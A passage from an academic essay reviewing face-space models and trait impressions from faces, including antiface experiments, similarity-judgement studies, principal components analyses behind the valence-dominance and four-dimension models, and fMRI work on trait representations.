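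These assumptions explain several findings. People recognise distinctive faces more easily than typical ones, because distinctive faces lie further out and have fewer neighbours to be mistaken for. But when people have to tell intact faces from jumbled ones, they take longer over the distinctive faces. Turning a face upside down makes its position less certain, which impairs recognition more for typical faces because they lie in the crowded middle. Someone who has mostly seen faces of one ethnicity has dimensions suited to telling those faces apart, so faces of other ethnicities bunch together.

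None of these explanations depends on knowing what the dimensions are. Valentine (2000) acknowledged that without this knowledge the theory lacks much of the mathematical precision of formal models. Lewis later used caricature recognition data to estimate that the space has between 15 and 22 dimensions, but this estimate does not show what those dimensions are.

Drawings of face space usually have two dimensions, which can mislead readers about how many faces lie near the centre. A face is close to the centre only if it is near average on every dimension, so the more dimensions there are, the rarer such faces are. With 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, almost every face would be about 32 units (the square root of 1,000) from the centre. Valentine and colleagues report that this fits how people rate faces, since people judge most faces to be moderately typical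 and very few to be highly typical.

Valentine offered two versions of the model. In the norm-based version, the brain encodes each face by how it differs from the average, so a face's direction from the centre identifies the person and its distance shows how distinctive the face is. In the exemplar-based version, the brain stores only the individual faces, and the average has no special role. Directions from the centre therefore matter more in the norm-based version, and psychologists have tried to test this with antifaces.

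### Seeing a face that isn't there

An antiface lies on the opposite side of the average face from a real face. If Adam's nose is wider than average and his chin shorter, anti-Adam has a narrow nose and a long chin. He looks like an ordinary person but not at all like Adam.

In the original experiment, published in 2001, researchers made an average face from 200 three-dimensional scans of heads. They drew a line from the average to each of four faces and called the position along each line "identity strength", with the average at 0 and the real face at 1. Participants learned to recognise the four faces, which *The Importance of Formalizing Computational Models of Face Adaptation Aftereffects* names as Adam, Jim, John and Henry. The researchers then showed them weakened versions of these faces for a fifth of a second each and asked which of the four they had seen. The recognition threshold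 was an identity strength of about 0.11. When shown the average face, participants guessed, choosing each name about a quarter of the time.

Participants then looked at an antiface, with an identity strength of −0.8, for five seconds before each test. After they looked at anti-Adam, the threshold for Adam dropped by about 0.125, to slightly on anti-Adam's side of the average. When shown the average face itself, they picked the person opposite the antiface more than 60 per cent of the time. Looking at somebody else's antiface made Adam harder to recognise. These participants had practised for many hours, but eight people with less than an hour's exposure showed a weaker effect, at about 45 per cent. The effect also persisted when participants moved their eyes between the two faces, so it doesn't come from tired cells in one part of the retina.

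The researchers had calculated these lines from scans of heads, and the lines predicted what people would see. The experiment also produced a clear error, because the average face is no more Adam than Henry. Harding's requirement that a representation can be wrong therefore seems easy to meet for identity. The evidence for traits is harder to interpret. Valentine and colleagues cite similar after-effects for judgements of personality. But if a face seems kinder after someone has looked at stern faces for a while, the part of the visual system that adapted might respond to the shape of the mouth rather than to kindness.

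It isn't settled whether antifaces favour the norm-based version. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* cites evidence that the effect is stronger along a line through the average than along a line between two other faces, even when the faces are equally dissimilar. In *Coding Facial Identity*, Jeffery, Burton and colleagues (2016) found that more extreme antifaces had larger effects up to a plateau, which counts against a code of many narrowly tuned groups of neurons. They also found that looking at the average face narrowed the range of faces people accepted as average, and concluded that one channel is tuned to the average itself. But Valentine and colleagues report that an exemplar-based computer model can also reproduce the after-effects.

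### Predicting how different two faces look

*Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people's judgements follow how real faces vary. The study used the Basel face model, a graphics program based on the principal components of 200 scanned adult heads. Each face is a point in the model's space, and distances are measured in standard deviations, so faces that are far apart differ a lot relative to how much real faces vary.

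The researchers generated 232 pairs of faces, covering the combinations of eight distances from the average face and eight angles between the two faces. Twenty-six people dragged the pairs up or down a large touchscreen, eight at a time, according to how different the two faces looked. An identical pair at the bottom and a maximally different pair at the top served as guides. Different people's arrangements agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.80.

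Distance in the face model predicted the judgements with a goodness of fit of 0.82 for a straight line and 0.86 for an S-shaped curve. The curve fits better because people distinguished more finely among pairs that were moderately different than among pairs that were nearly identical or very far apart.

Jozwik and colleagues compared 16 models. The best was VGG-Face, a neural network trained to identify people from photographs, but several others did nearly as well, including GIST, a summary of simple patterns in an image, and a network trained to recognise objects. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.81 with one another, and a weighted combination of all the models did no better than the best one alone. So a model can match human judgements of distance without having the same dimensions as people. The test was easy for the simpler models because every face looked straight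 ahead under the same lighting.

The researchers also built a model from only the four directions that best captured height, weight, age and gender, and it did much worse than the leading models. They suggest that people use other dimensions, or more dimensions, when they compare faces. But any model with only four dimensions would be at a disadvantage, since the full model's predictions improved rapidly between one principal component and ten. The researchers also note that the faces may not have varied enough in these four respects. The result shows that the four named directions miss much of what people notice, but people may still notice age and gender.

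Jozwik and colleagues also tested whether the direction of a difference matters. They made a second set of pairs with the same distances and angles but pointing in other directions, and fifteen people judged both sets. Their judgements of the two sets correlated at 0.76 and 0.77, compared with 0.85 when they judged the first set twice. They judged the second set six months later, which may explain some of the drop, so the space is nearly the same in all directions.

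If the space were exactly the same in all directions, similarity judgements could not show which directions are trait dimensions. A step towards older faces would look just as large as an equally long step in an unnamed direction.

### How odd-one-out choices can produce axes

Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, derived distinct axes from similarity judgements. They showed 1,645 online annotators three faces at a time and asked which person looked least like the other two. They collected 638,180 choices about 4,921 faces, covering only 0.003 per cent of the possible trios.

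Using trios means that each pair of faces appears with different third faces. People may readily pair two elderly men when the third face is a young woman's, but not when it is another elderly man's. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, which applies the method to pictures of objects, defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people will group them together across many different third images.

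Andrews and colleagues trained a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers from which they could predict the choices. To calculate the similarity s of two faces, they multiply matching numbers and add the products. The probability that face k is the odd one out is then

p(k) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)].

If the similarities of the pairs AB, AC and BC are 2, 1 and 0, C is the odd one out 67 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and A 9 per cent.

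Rotating all the points together wouldn't change these similarities, so the choices alone can't determine the axes. The researchers fixed them by penalising the network for using large or negative numbers. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees would move two faces at (2, 0) and (0, 2) to (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). Their similarity would still be 0, but the sizes of the numbers would add up to 5.66 instead of 4, and one number would be negative, so the penalty favours the original axes. In effect, the researchers assumed that each face has a few features to some degree and lacks the rest. This is plausible for beards, but less so for a trait on which every face would have some value.

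The network used 22 of the 128 dimensions available to it. The number depends on how heavily the researchers penalise large values, and they kept this penalty low so that distinct features wouldn't merge. Retraining the network produced the same dimensions, although 8 of the 22 were almost duplicates of another. The network correctly predicted 61.9 per cent of the choices left out of its training. People disagree so much that, on another set of trios, even a perfect model would have reached only about 65.5 per cent.

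The researchers named the dimensions afterwards. For each one, they sorted the faces into a hundred columns from highest to lowest and asked people to describe what they saw. They grouped the 708 descriptions into 35 topics and compared these with the labels that existing face classifiers gave to the same pictures. They then chose names such as "male", "east asian", "elderly", "wide face" and "smiling expression".

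Some of these dimensions could reasonably have been given other names. For the "wide face" dimension, the most common topics were face shape, facial expression and weight, and the classifiers' labels included "double chin", "high cheekbones" and "smiling". For "balding", the labels included "gray hair" and "wearing necktie". The names are reasonable summaries, but they don't show which of these features the annotators were responding to.

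Andrews and colleagues checked the dimensions in several ways:

- They asked people to place 20 new faces in the sorted columns without telling them what the columns meant. The similarities calculated from these placements had a correlation of 0.83 with those from the network, or 0.86 when the model allowed for differences between annotators.
- They compared positions on the dimensions for gender and race with other people's ratings of how typical each face was of its category, and found positive correlations.
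- They used single dimensions to classify faces in other collections of photographs, and did about as well as with networks trained on labelled pictures.

The placement test is good evidence that people can see the order of the faces along each dimension. Participants never saw the dimensions' names, so it doesn't test whether those are right. The typicality ratings test the names, but only for gender and race.

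None of the names above refers to a character trait. People could still take dominance into account, since it could be a combination of several dimensions, such as "male", "wide face" and a lack of smiling.

### Does the whole space shape each experience?

Fleming and Shea distinguish two views about how a quality space relates to experience. On the instantiated-relations view, the only relations people experience are those between things they are experiencing now. Someone who sees a red patch beside an orange one experiences their similarity, but not how either colour relates to the rest of the colour space. Fleming and Shea compare this to a thermometer. The mercury could have stood at other levels, but a single reading doesn't represent how the current level relates to those others.

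On the whole-structure view, every experience depends on the entire space, including experiences the person isn't having. An experience is like the blue dot on a phone's map, which represents where you are in relation to everything else there. The view implies that if someone lost the ability to see certain colours, even ones very unlike red, red would look different too. It also implies that a creature that could only ever see a single flash of light would not see it as having any particular colour.

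An experiment could in principle decide between the two views. Researchers would record the pattern of brain activity when someone sees red, then alter another part of the activation space, for example by stopping some neurons from firing. They would then re-create the original pattern exactly, perhaps by activating the neurons with light. If red now looked different, the whole-structure view would be right, and if it looked the same, the instantiated-relations view would be right.

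Re-creating the pattern is essential, as Fleming and Shea illustrate by comparing the activation space to a sheet with a red dot. Cutting a piece out of a rubber sheet can shift the dot because the rest of the sheet deforms, whereas cutting a piece out of a paper sheet changes only the dot's surroundings. The whole-structure view predicts that the experience will change even in the paper case. The antiface effect can't settle the question, because looking at anti-Adam probably changes the brain's response to the average face, as with the rubber sheet. Fleming and Shea also cite a study in which training strengthened the connections between two points in the visual field and changed how far apart other, untrained points looked. They find the result intriguing, but it supports the whole-structure view only if the patterns for the untrained points stayed the same.

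The necessary techniques are most readily available in animals, which can't describe what they experience. Fleming and Shea suggest starting with tests in which animals judge how similar things are while some of their neurons are switched off.

The two views differ about a face seen on its own. On the whole-structure view, looking more dominant than most other faces could be part of how that face looks. On the instantiated-relations view, another face would have to be present for the comparison to be part of the experience. The structure doesn't supply the word "dominant" on either view. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, hold that science can identify an experience only by its position among other experiences, and accept that this makes two arrangements with exactly the same relations indistinguishable. The labels on the dimensions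 reflect the features in which experiences differ, and researchers often have to find these features by measuring the stimulus or the brain.

### Seeing a face as dominant

Berger and Rosenthal's *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* suggests where such a label might come from. They distinguish low-level properties, such as colour, shape and size, from high-level ones, such as being a dog. We perceive low-level properties through mental qualities, the properties of our mental states that let us tell one stimulus from another. Each mental quality has a place in a quality space and represents the stimulus it lets us pick out. It can also be wrong, because a mental quality of red is accurate only if something red caused it.

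To see a dog as a dog, we also need the same concept of a dog that we use in thinking about dogs. Berger and Rosenthal argue that a cluster of mental qualities is not enough, because seeing a dog differs from seeing a collection of dog-like qualities, which a dog mannequin also has. They say that only seeing a dog entitles us to think there is a mammal in front of us. They add that the qualities involved in seeing dogs are too varied to form a suitable cluster.

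On this account, dominance would be a high-level property. A position in quality space could represent the width of a jaw or the angle of an eyebrow, and a person would see the face as dominant by applying a concept to it. They could then go wrong by seeing the jaw as wider than it is, or by seeing the jaw correctly but wrongly taking its owner to be dominant.

The argument from variety is weaker for a trait like dominance than for a dog. Faces that look dominant can differ in many other ways and still have similar positions along one direction, because projecting onto that direction ignores differences at right angles to it. The mannequin argument seems stronger. A face far along the direction might belong to a timid person or a statue, so its position alone doesn't amount to seeing someone as dominant.

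*Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* (Gauker, 2017) denies that perception contains concepts. Gauker sees no way to decide whether the content of your perception of a wooden armchair is "that's a chair", "that's a wooden armchair" or "that's a piece of furniture". The same difficulty arises for a face that might look dominant, threatening or strong. He proposes that a perception is just a mark in a similarity space, and that experience can add dimensions to the space. Someone who has lived with a dog for years may come to see other animals as more or less like that dog. By the same reasoning, a person with a domineering teacher might acquire a dimension of similarity to the teacher's face, and an observer might call it "dominance". The dimension would measure resemblance to one person, whose dominance may have had nothing to do with the face.

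### Do similarity judgements reflect experience alone?

All these positions assume that we can find out how similar experiences are to each other. Fleming and Shea note that psychologists can build similarity spaces for facial identity, emotions and even the meanings of thoughts, but that this leaves open, in each case, whether people judge similarity only by what the experience is like.

Judgements of how alike two faces are may not depend only on how the faces look. Andrews and colleagues told their annotators to ignore facial expression, yet one dimension was for smiling and another for neutral expressions. They also estimated how much weight each annotator gave each dimension. When they swapped these weights at random between annotators, accuracy fell from 61.7 to 52.8 per cent, and the weights predicted an annotator's nationality fairly well. Perhaps faces look different to people from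 different countries, or perhaps they look much the same and people disagree about which differences count. We can't tell which from the annotators' choices. Jozwik and colleagues asked their participants to mark the point below which two pictures looked like the same person. They suspect that some participants imagined how a person would look after ageing, getting a tan or losing weight, which goes beyond comparing how two faces look.

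People also draw on both appearance and knowledge when they judge how alike objects are. *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses 66 dimensions derived from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. Some dimensions, such as "red" and "round", describe how an object looks, while others, such as "animal-related", depend on knowing what it is.

One way to separate how a face looks from what people infer about it is to change the instructions. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an experiment in which people compared objects by appearance, by what they are for, or by where they would find them together. A red cricket ball goes with an apple by appearance and with a cricket bat by use. Researchers could ask some people to compare only how faces look and others to compare what the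 people seem to be like. If a direction that predicted ratings of dominance appeared only in the second group's choices, it would probably come from what people infer about a face. If it appeared in both groups' choices, it might be part of how faces look, or the first group might have been unable to ignore their impressions of character.

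## Trustworthiness and dominance as dimensions of face ratings

Psychologists can also ask people to rate how trustworthy, intelligent or aggressive each face looks, rather than how alike two faces look. Researchers then search for a few dimensions that summarise the ratings. They choose which traits to ask about, how many dimensions to keep and where to put the axes, and each choice can change the names of the dimensions, even though people rated named traits.

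### Thirteen ratings of 66 faces

The best-known dimensions come from *The functional basis of face evaluation* (Oosterhof and Todorov, 2008). The researchers showed 55 students photographs of amateur actors aged 20 to 30, all with neutral expressions and grey T-shirts, and asked them to write down everything that came to mind about each person. The students produced 1,134 descriptions of 66 faces. Fourteen traits, such as responsible and aggressive, covered 68 per cent of these. Most of the rest concerned attributes such as physical features, age, sex and occupation, and the researchers left them out. They added dominance, which was not among the 14 traits, because it is central to existing theories of how people see each other.

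Another 327 people rated the faces from 1 to 9, with a separate group for each trait. The researchers dropped two traits on which the raters hardly agreed, which left 13. The average ratings for these were very reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Averages can be this reliable even when pairs of raters agree only weakly, because individual differences cancel out. With about 22 raters per trait, an average correlation of 0.29 between pairs is enough to reach 0.90.

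The ratings were highly correlated. For example, faces that looked attractive also tended to look trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.79. Oosterhof and Todorov used principal components analysis to reduce the ratings to a few dimensions.

### A small example of principal components

Suppose people rate faces for how kind and how clever they look, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.6. If we scale each rating to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the total variance is 2. The first component in a principal component analysis is the direction along which the faces vary most. Its weights are (1, 1)/√2, which add the two ratings together, and its variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/2 = 1.6. The second component must be at right angles to the first, so its weights are (1, −1)/√2 and its variance is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6)/2 = 0.4. The two components therefore account for 80 and 20 per cent of the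 variance.

A face scores high on the first component if it looks both kind and clever, and high on the second if it looks kinder than it looks clever, so neither component measures kindness or cleverness alone. Ratings of kindness and cleverness each have a correlation of 0.89 with the first component. We might name that component "merit", but the name would be our interpretation, because the analysis produces only the weights.

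Now suppose we also ask how brainy each face looks, and everyone gives the same ratings as they did for cleverness. The first component's correlation with cleverness rises to 0.97, and its correlation with kindness falls to 0.78. "Cleverness" now seems a good name for the component, although nobody sees any face differently.

The result also depends on how many components we keep. A common rule is to keep only those with more variance than a single rating, which here means more than 1. In the two-rating example, this removes the second component, and with it any difference between looking kind and looking clever. We could instead keep both components and rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives us back kindness and cleverness, each with half the total variance. These axes describe the faces just as well, but positions on them are correlated, unlike positions on the components.

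### How the components became valence and dominance

In Oosterhof and Todorov's analysis, the first component accounted for 63.3 per cent of the variance and the second for 18.3 per cent. The third accounted for less than 6 per cent and had no clear interpretation, so they dropped it. All the favourable traits correlated positively with the first component and all the unfavourable ones negatively, so they interpreted it as valence, or how positively people evaluate a face. The second component was most strongly related to dominance, aggressiveness and confidence, and they called it dominance.

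They then proposed using ratings of trustworthiness to approximate the first component and ratings of dominance to approximate the second, since these were the closest matches. This was partly circular, because both ratings had helped to determine the components, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them. Trustworthiness still correlated at 0.92 with the new first component, and dominance at 0.87 with the new second component. The choice of traits hardly affected the result for trustworthiness, but it had more effect on the result for dominance. When they used only the five traits that the students had mentioned most often, dominance correlated at 0.53 with the second component, and adding a sixth trait raised this to 0.77.

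Trustworthiness was only slightly better than several other traits as a stand-in for the first component. In the original analysis, its correlation with that component was 0.94, compared with 0.93 for emotional stability, 0.91 for responsibility and sociability, and 0.90 for caring. Dominance had a much clearer lead on the second component, at 0.93, with aggressiveness next at 0.66. Oosterhof and Todorov say that the two ratings only approximate broader dimensions, but this is easy to forget when an axis is labelled "trustworthiness".

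Other researchers have reused the names on weaker grounds. *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality* analyses ratings of trustworthiness, attractiveness and typicality. It interprets the second component as dominance, following Oosterhof and Todorov, although none of the ratings was of dominance and the component accounted for only 1.85 per cent of the variance. *Geometric morphometric analysis of Japanese female facial shape* calls a component "dominance", but "elegance" would fit at least as well, because faces score highly on it if they look fresh, graceful and dignified rather than cheerful and open-minded.

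### A computer model that changes faces

Oosterhof and Todorov also wanted to know which features of a face produce these impressions. They used FaceGen, a graphics program based on laser scans of heads, to describe the shape of a face with 50 numbers. They generated 300 random faces with neutral expressions and had 29 people rate them for trustworthiness and 25 people rate them for dominance. For each trait, they then calculated the direction in the 50-dimensional space along which the ratings changed most. This is much like fitting a probe, except that the space describes face shapes rather than neural activity.

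The trustworthiness and dominance directions were not at right angles. Each step towards looking more dominant also moved a face about 0.47 of a step towards looking untrustworthy, so Oosterhof and Todorov rotated the dominance direction by 28 degrees to remove the overlap. They note that the rotation seems to have removed features resembling anger and happiness. The model's "dominance" is therefore closer to dominance with trustworthiness held fixed, which differs somewhat from what the raters judged.

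To test the model, the researchers generated 20 new faces and made seven versions of each face per trait, ranging from 4.5 standard deviations below the starting face to 4.5 above. New participants' ratings followed the model's predictions. Dominance ratings rose linearly with the model's dominance values. Participants noticed differences in trustworthiness more readily among untrustworthy-looking faces, and their trustworthiness ratings dipped slightly for the faces at the trustworthy extreme.

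This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the faces and the ratings changed as predicted. It still doesn't show that "trustworthiness" is the best name for what changed. When the researchers exaggerated the differences to eight standard deviations and asked shoppers which emotion each face showed, the shoppers tended to call the untrustworthy extreme angry and the trustworthy extreme happy. The dominance direction ran from feminine, babyish faces to masculine, mature ones. When the researchers masked the eyes, nose and mouth, only the dominance direction still affected how mature the faces looked.

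Oosterhof and Todorov conclude that people overgeneralise, so that a neutral face that resembles a smiling one looks trustworthy, and one that looks physically strong seems dominant. Moving a face in the model's trustworthiness direction also makes it look happier, so we can't use the model to decide whether "looks trustworthy" or "looks slightly happy" is the better label for that direction.

The model can also produce other traits. Faces that look threatening should look both untrustworthy and dominant, so the researchers constructed a threat direction halfway between those two. It was almost identical to the direction they got from people's ratings of threat, with one standard deviation along the constructed direction corresponding to 0.98 along the rated one. They rightly present this as a success for the two-dimensional model, but it also means that we could use threat as one of the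 axes. The other axis would run from faces that look weak and untrustworthy to faces that look strong and trustworthy, and this pair would describe the same faces as well as the original pair does.

### The same faces with two, three or four dimensions

People have far more than thirteen words for describing each other. Lin, Keles and Adolphs (2021), in *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces*, started with 482 adjectives and six nouns. They used a neural network trained on text to find words with similar meanings, and cut the list to 100 by keeping the clearest and most common of these. In a similar way, they chose 100 photographs of white adults with neutral expressions, making the faces as varied as possible. They then collected 750,000 ratings from 1,500 people online.

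They analysed the ratings with factor analysis, which is related to principal components analysis but assumes that a few hidden factors cause the ratings and that anything those factors don't explain is error. Four of the five methods they used to choose the number of factors gave four, which they named warmth, competence, femininity and youth. Principal components analysis gave the same four dimensions, so the difference from Oosterhof and Todorov's results wasn't due to the choice of statistical method.

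The difference came from the choice of traits. When Lin and colleagues analyzed only the 13 of their ratings that best matched Oosterhof and Todorov's, they recovered valence and dominance. They used the same method to recover a three-dimensional model that other researchers had proposed.

| Ratings included in the analysis | Dimensions found |
|---|---|
| 13 traits like Oosterhof and Todorov's | Valence, dominance |
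| 13 traits like those in the three-dimensional model | Approachability, youthful attractiveness, dominance |
| 92 of the 100 traits (eight were unsuitable for the analysis) | Warmth, competence, femininity, youth |

The faces and raters came from the same study each time. Warmth had a correlation of only 0.41 with valence, and competence had a correlation of 0.01 with dominance, so the larger set of dimensions is not just the smaller one with two more added.

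Part of the explanation is that the two teams counted different things as traits. Lin and colleagues included any lasting characteristic that people attribute to a face, so they asked how feminine and youthful each face looked. Oosterhof and Todorov had set aside the students' remarks about age and sex, which made femininity or youth much less likely to emerge as a dimension.

Lin and colleagues compared the four-dimensional model with the older two- and three-dimensional models by using two ratings per dimension to predict the remaining ratings. After adjustment for the number of predictors, the four-dimensional model explained 81 per cent of the variance on average, and the older models explained 72 per cent each. Extra predictors alone don't explain the improvement, because the three-dimensional model used more predictors than the two-dimensional one and did no better.

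Lin and colleagues also tested 210 people in North America, Latvia, Peru, the Philippines, India, Kenya and Gaza, who each spent about ten hours rating every face on every trait. Four dimensions fitted best everywhere except Kenya and Gaza. In all seven places, the correlations between traits resembled those in the online sample, with similarity ranging from 0.75 in India to 0.96 in North America. But for the 86 individuals with complete data, similarity ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. People who rated the same face inconsistently tended to score lower, so some of this variation is noise. Still, a space built from averages may poorly describe how a particular person sees faces.

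The relationships between trait ratings also depend on which faces are rated. Stolier, Hehman and Freeman, in *A Dynamic Structure of Social Trait Space*, point out that attractiveness goes with trustworthiness when all the faces are of similar ages, but with youthfulness when their ages vary. Looking dominant also lowers a face's perceived trustworthiness more for women than for men, and less for older people, so the angle between "trustworthy" and "dominant" depends partly on whose faces are in the set.

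### Where the two-dimensional model held up

Researchers in 41 countries have repeated Oosterhof and Todorov's study with 11,570 participants from 11 world regions. The participants rated 120 Black, white, Asian and Latin faces on the original 13 traits, in a language suited to their country. The criteria, which the researchers set in advance, required the first component to correlate above 0.7 with trustworthiness and below 0.5 with dominance, and the second component to show the reverse.

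With the original method, 10 of the 11 regions met these criteria. The exception was Eastern Europe, where dominance correlated at 0.60 with the first component, so faces that looked dominant also tended to make a good impression. Nine regions had a third component just above the cut-off, but it explained little variance.

Dominance was also slightly more favourable than in 2008. Its correlation with the first component was −0.24 in the original study but positive in all 11 regions of the new one. One reason may be that the new study defined dominance for participants as "strong and important", which makes it sound more like a compliment.

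The researchers then used factor analysis with factors that could correlate. Oosterhof and Todorov's data still met the criteria, but data from none of the 11 regions did, including the United States and Canada. Every region's data required more than two factors. A difference between the West and everywhere else therefore can't explain the model's failure under this analysis.

Valence and dominance may still have been present. The criteria required each of them to match a single factor, and with three or four factors and rotated axes, valence could be spread over several. The researchers warn against comparing individual factors between solutions with different numbers of factors. In a similar result for bodies, *The valence-dominance model applies to body perception* reports three principal components but two factors for a comparable list of traits. One of those factors combined dominance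 with sociability, which had grouped with trustworthiness in the face ratings.

Principal components analysis summarises the ratings without assuming anything about what produced them. Factor analysis treats the dimensions as hidden causes of the ratings, which is closer to the idea that people first register how dominant a face looks and then base other ratings on it. The cross-regional results support valence and dominance as a summary that works nearly everywhere, but they give much less support to the idea that the same two hidden causes produce the ratings everywhere.

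### Beliefs about which traits go together

Ratings of two traits could be correlated because both depend on the same facial features, or because people believe the traits go together. If you think kind people are usually intelligent, a face that looks kind may also look intelligent to you.

*The conceptual structure of face impressions* (Stolier, Hehman and colleagues, 2018) measured these beliefs without showing any faces. The researchers asked 113 people questions such as how likely a trustworthy person is to be dominant, for every pair of 13 traits. Another 415 people rated 90 faces, each on one trait. The researchers ranked the pairs of traits by how closely people thought they were related and by how closely the face ratings were correlated, then compared the rankings using representational similarity analysis. The rankings had a correlation of 0.82, or 0.84 when the researchers used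 Oosterhof and Todorov's face ratings.

Individual beliefs about how traits are related also mattered. In one experiment, 206 people each rated faces on two traits and then said how closely they thought the traits were related. The more closely they thought the traits were related, the more similar their two sets of ratings tended to be, with a correlation of 0.34. In another experiment, 185 people repeatedly chose which of two computer-generated faces showed more of a trait. From these choices, the researchers calculated the direction in face space that each person used for the trait. People who thought two traits were closely related tended to use more similar directions for them, with a correlation of 0.40. Someone who believes that agreeable people are open to new experiences is therefore likely to have "agreeable" and "open" directions that lie closer together.

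These results are only correlations, and the raters may have treated some of the words as synonyms. Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2019), in *Trait knowledge forms a common structure across social cognition*, address both problems. They replaced the trait words in the rating tasks with descriptions of behaviour, such as being likely to agree with others. The match between beliefs and face ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.58, so the wording may have contributed to the match, but much of it remained. They also told people, through a fake science article, that two traits go together or that they don't, and this changed how the two traits were related in people's ratings of faces.

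The same structure appeared in ratings of famous people and social groups, which people can make from what they know or assume, without seeing a face. Valence and dominance may therefore reflect, at least in part, how people think about character in general. Faces also matter, because changing their shape changes the ratings, but an analysis of the ratings alone can't separate the two influences. If a network's activity has the same geometry as people's trait ratings, the network might have learned people's beliefs about character along with what they see in faces.

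### Looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

Impressions of character from faces are mostly inaccurate. Oosterhof and Todorov cite a study in which judgements of honesty accounted for 4 per cent of the variance in how honestly people behaved, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. If apparent and actual honesty follow a normal distribution, about 56 per cent of the people who look more honest than average would be more honest than average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Other studies found no relationship, or a negative one. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues combined the evidence on trustworthiness in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2021) and described the accuracy as modest and unlikely to be of practical use.

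Whether a direction is accurate therefore depends on whether it stands for being trustworthy or for looking trustworthy. Suppose raters give Anna's face an average of 7 and Ben's an average of 3, but Anna cheats her friends and Ben is honest. A direction that puts Anna far above Ben is accurate for both of them if it means "looks trustworthy to these raters", but for neither if it means "is trustworthy". If raters in another country gave Anna a 4 and Ben a 6, the direction would still match the original raters' judgments, but it would no longer match how people in general see the two faces.

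Oosterhof and Todorov asked their raters, "How [trait term] is this person?" If the answers are taken literally, a rater who gives Anna a 7 is making a false claim about her. Yet the average of these answers accurately records the impression she makes. A probe that predicts the average therefore predicts that impression, even though each rating was a judgement about the person.

In *The unique contributions of perceiver and target characteristics*, Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues found that who is judging affects ratings of character, such as dominance, more than ratings of appearance, such as youthfulness and attractiveness. Averaging the ratings hides these differences between raters, so a direction fitted to the average might not match any one rater's impressions.

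Oosterhof and Todorov's explanation suggests another possible content for the perceiver's mental state. If people find a neutral face untrustworthy because the mechanism that detects anger responds to it, that state might mean "this person is angry". It would then be wrong about any calm person with a naturally low brow, whether or not they are honest. But this depends on what the mechanism is for, which the ratings don't show. People could also have learned from stories and films which faces go with which characters.

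We can test whether a human rater judged Anna's character or her face by telling the rater that Anna cheats her friends. If the rater lowers the rating, it was probably about Anna's character. If the rater keeps it at 7 and says that Anna still looks honest, it was about her face.

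## Trait dimensions in recordings from the human brain

Ratings alone can't show whether people see faces along dimensions such as trustworthiness and dominance, or whether these dimensions only summarise the answers people give. Several research groups have therefore looked for the same dimensions in brain activity. A match between a dimension and activity in a brain region has at least three possible explanations. The region might represent the impression itself, such as how trustworthy a face looks. It might represent a visible feature that influences the impression, such as the curve of the mouth. Or it might represent the answer a person is about to give to the researchers' question.

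Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons, so each axis of the activation space represents a voxel rather than a neuron. Researchers can also record from single neurons in patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

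### A trait space in the middle temporal gyrus

*A Multidimensional Neural Representation of Face Impressions* (2024), a study led by Jonathan Freeman at Columbia University, looked for trustworthiness and dominance together in brain activity. The researchers scanned 26 people. Participants viewed pairs of faces in the scanner and afterwards judged how trustworthy and dominant the faces were, according to *Face the truth*, a Scimex news item about the study. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether faces that were close together in a space with these two dimensions produced similar patterns of brain activity.

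They did so in the middle temporal gyrus on both sides of the brain, a region that helps to process many kinds of concepts, including social ones. The effect was fairly consistent across participants and didn't depend on whether they believed that faces reveal character. Some other regions, involved in reasoning about people and in knowledge about individuals, showed the same effect only in participants who did believe this. *Towards a Richer Model of Social Perception* (Chwe, 2025), a dissertation that Freeman supervised, likewise describes two complementary systems for representing social information from faces.

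The researchers describe the effect in the middle temporal gyrus as automatic, so it is unlikely to reflect only a judgement they had asked participants to make. But the region also helps process concepts, and its activity might represent trait concepts that faces bring to mind. That activity could still match the trait space, because Stolier and colleagues found that people's beliefs about which traits go together have much the same structure as their ratings of faces. Researchers could test this by showing people descriptions of behaviour instead of faces and checking whether the same patterns appear.

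The match also doesn't show that the two axes have the right names, since a rotated space with threat as one of its axes could fit equally well. One dimension could produce much of the match by itself. If two dimensions are independent and vary equally, squared distances along one correlate at about 0.71 with squared distances in the whole plane. Evidence for both dimensions therefore requires testing each one separately.

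### What a control for visual similarity leaves open

Freeman's team found that visual similarity couldn't explain their result. This makes it unlikely that the region simply responds to how alike two faces look overall, but it's much weaker evidence against the region responding to a single visual feature.

Suppose faces vary equally on 100 independent features, and a brain region responds only to the curve of the mouth. Across pairs of faces, the squared difference in mouth curve has a correlation of 1/√100, or 0.1, with the total squared difference across all features. Controlling for the total therefore removes only 1 per cent of the variance in the mouth differences. If the curve of the mouth also influences ratings of trustworthiness, the region's activity will still match those ratings after this control. A better control would hold fixed the features most likely to explain the match,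 such as the mouth and brow, as in Pohl and colleagues' example of the apples.

### Face regions and famous people

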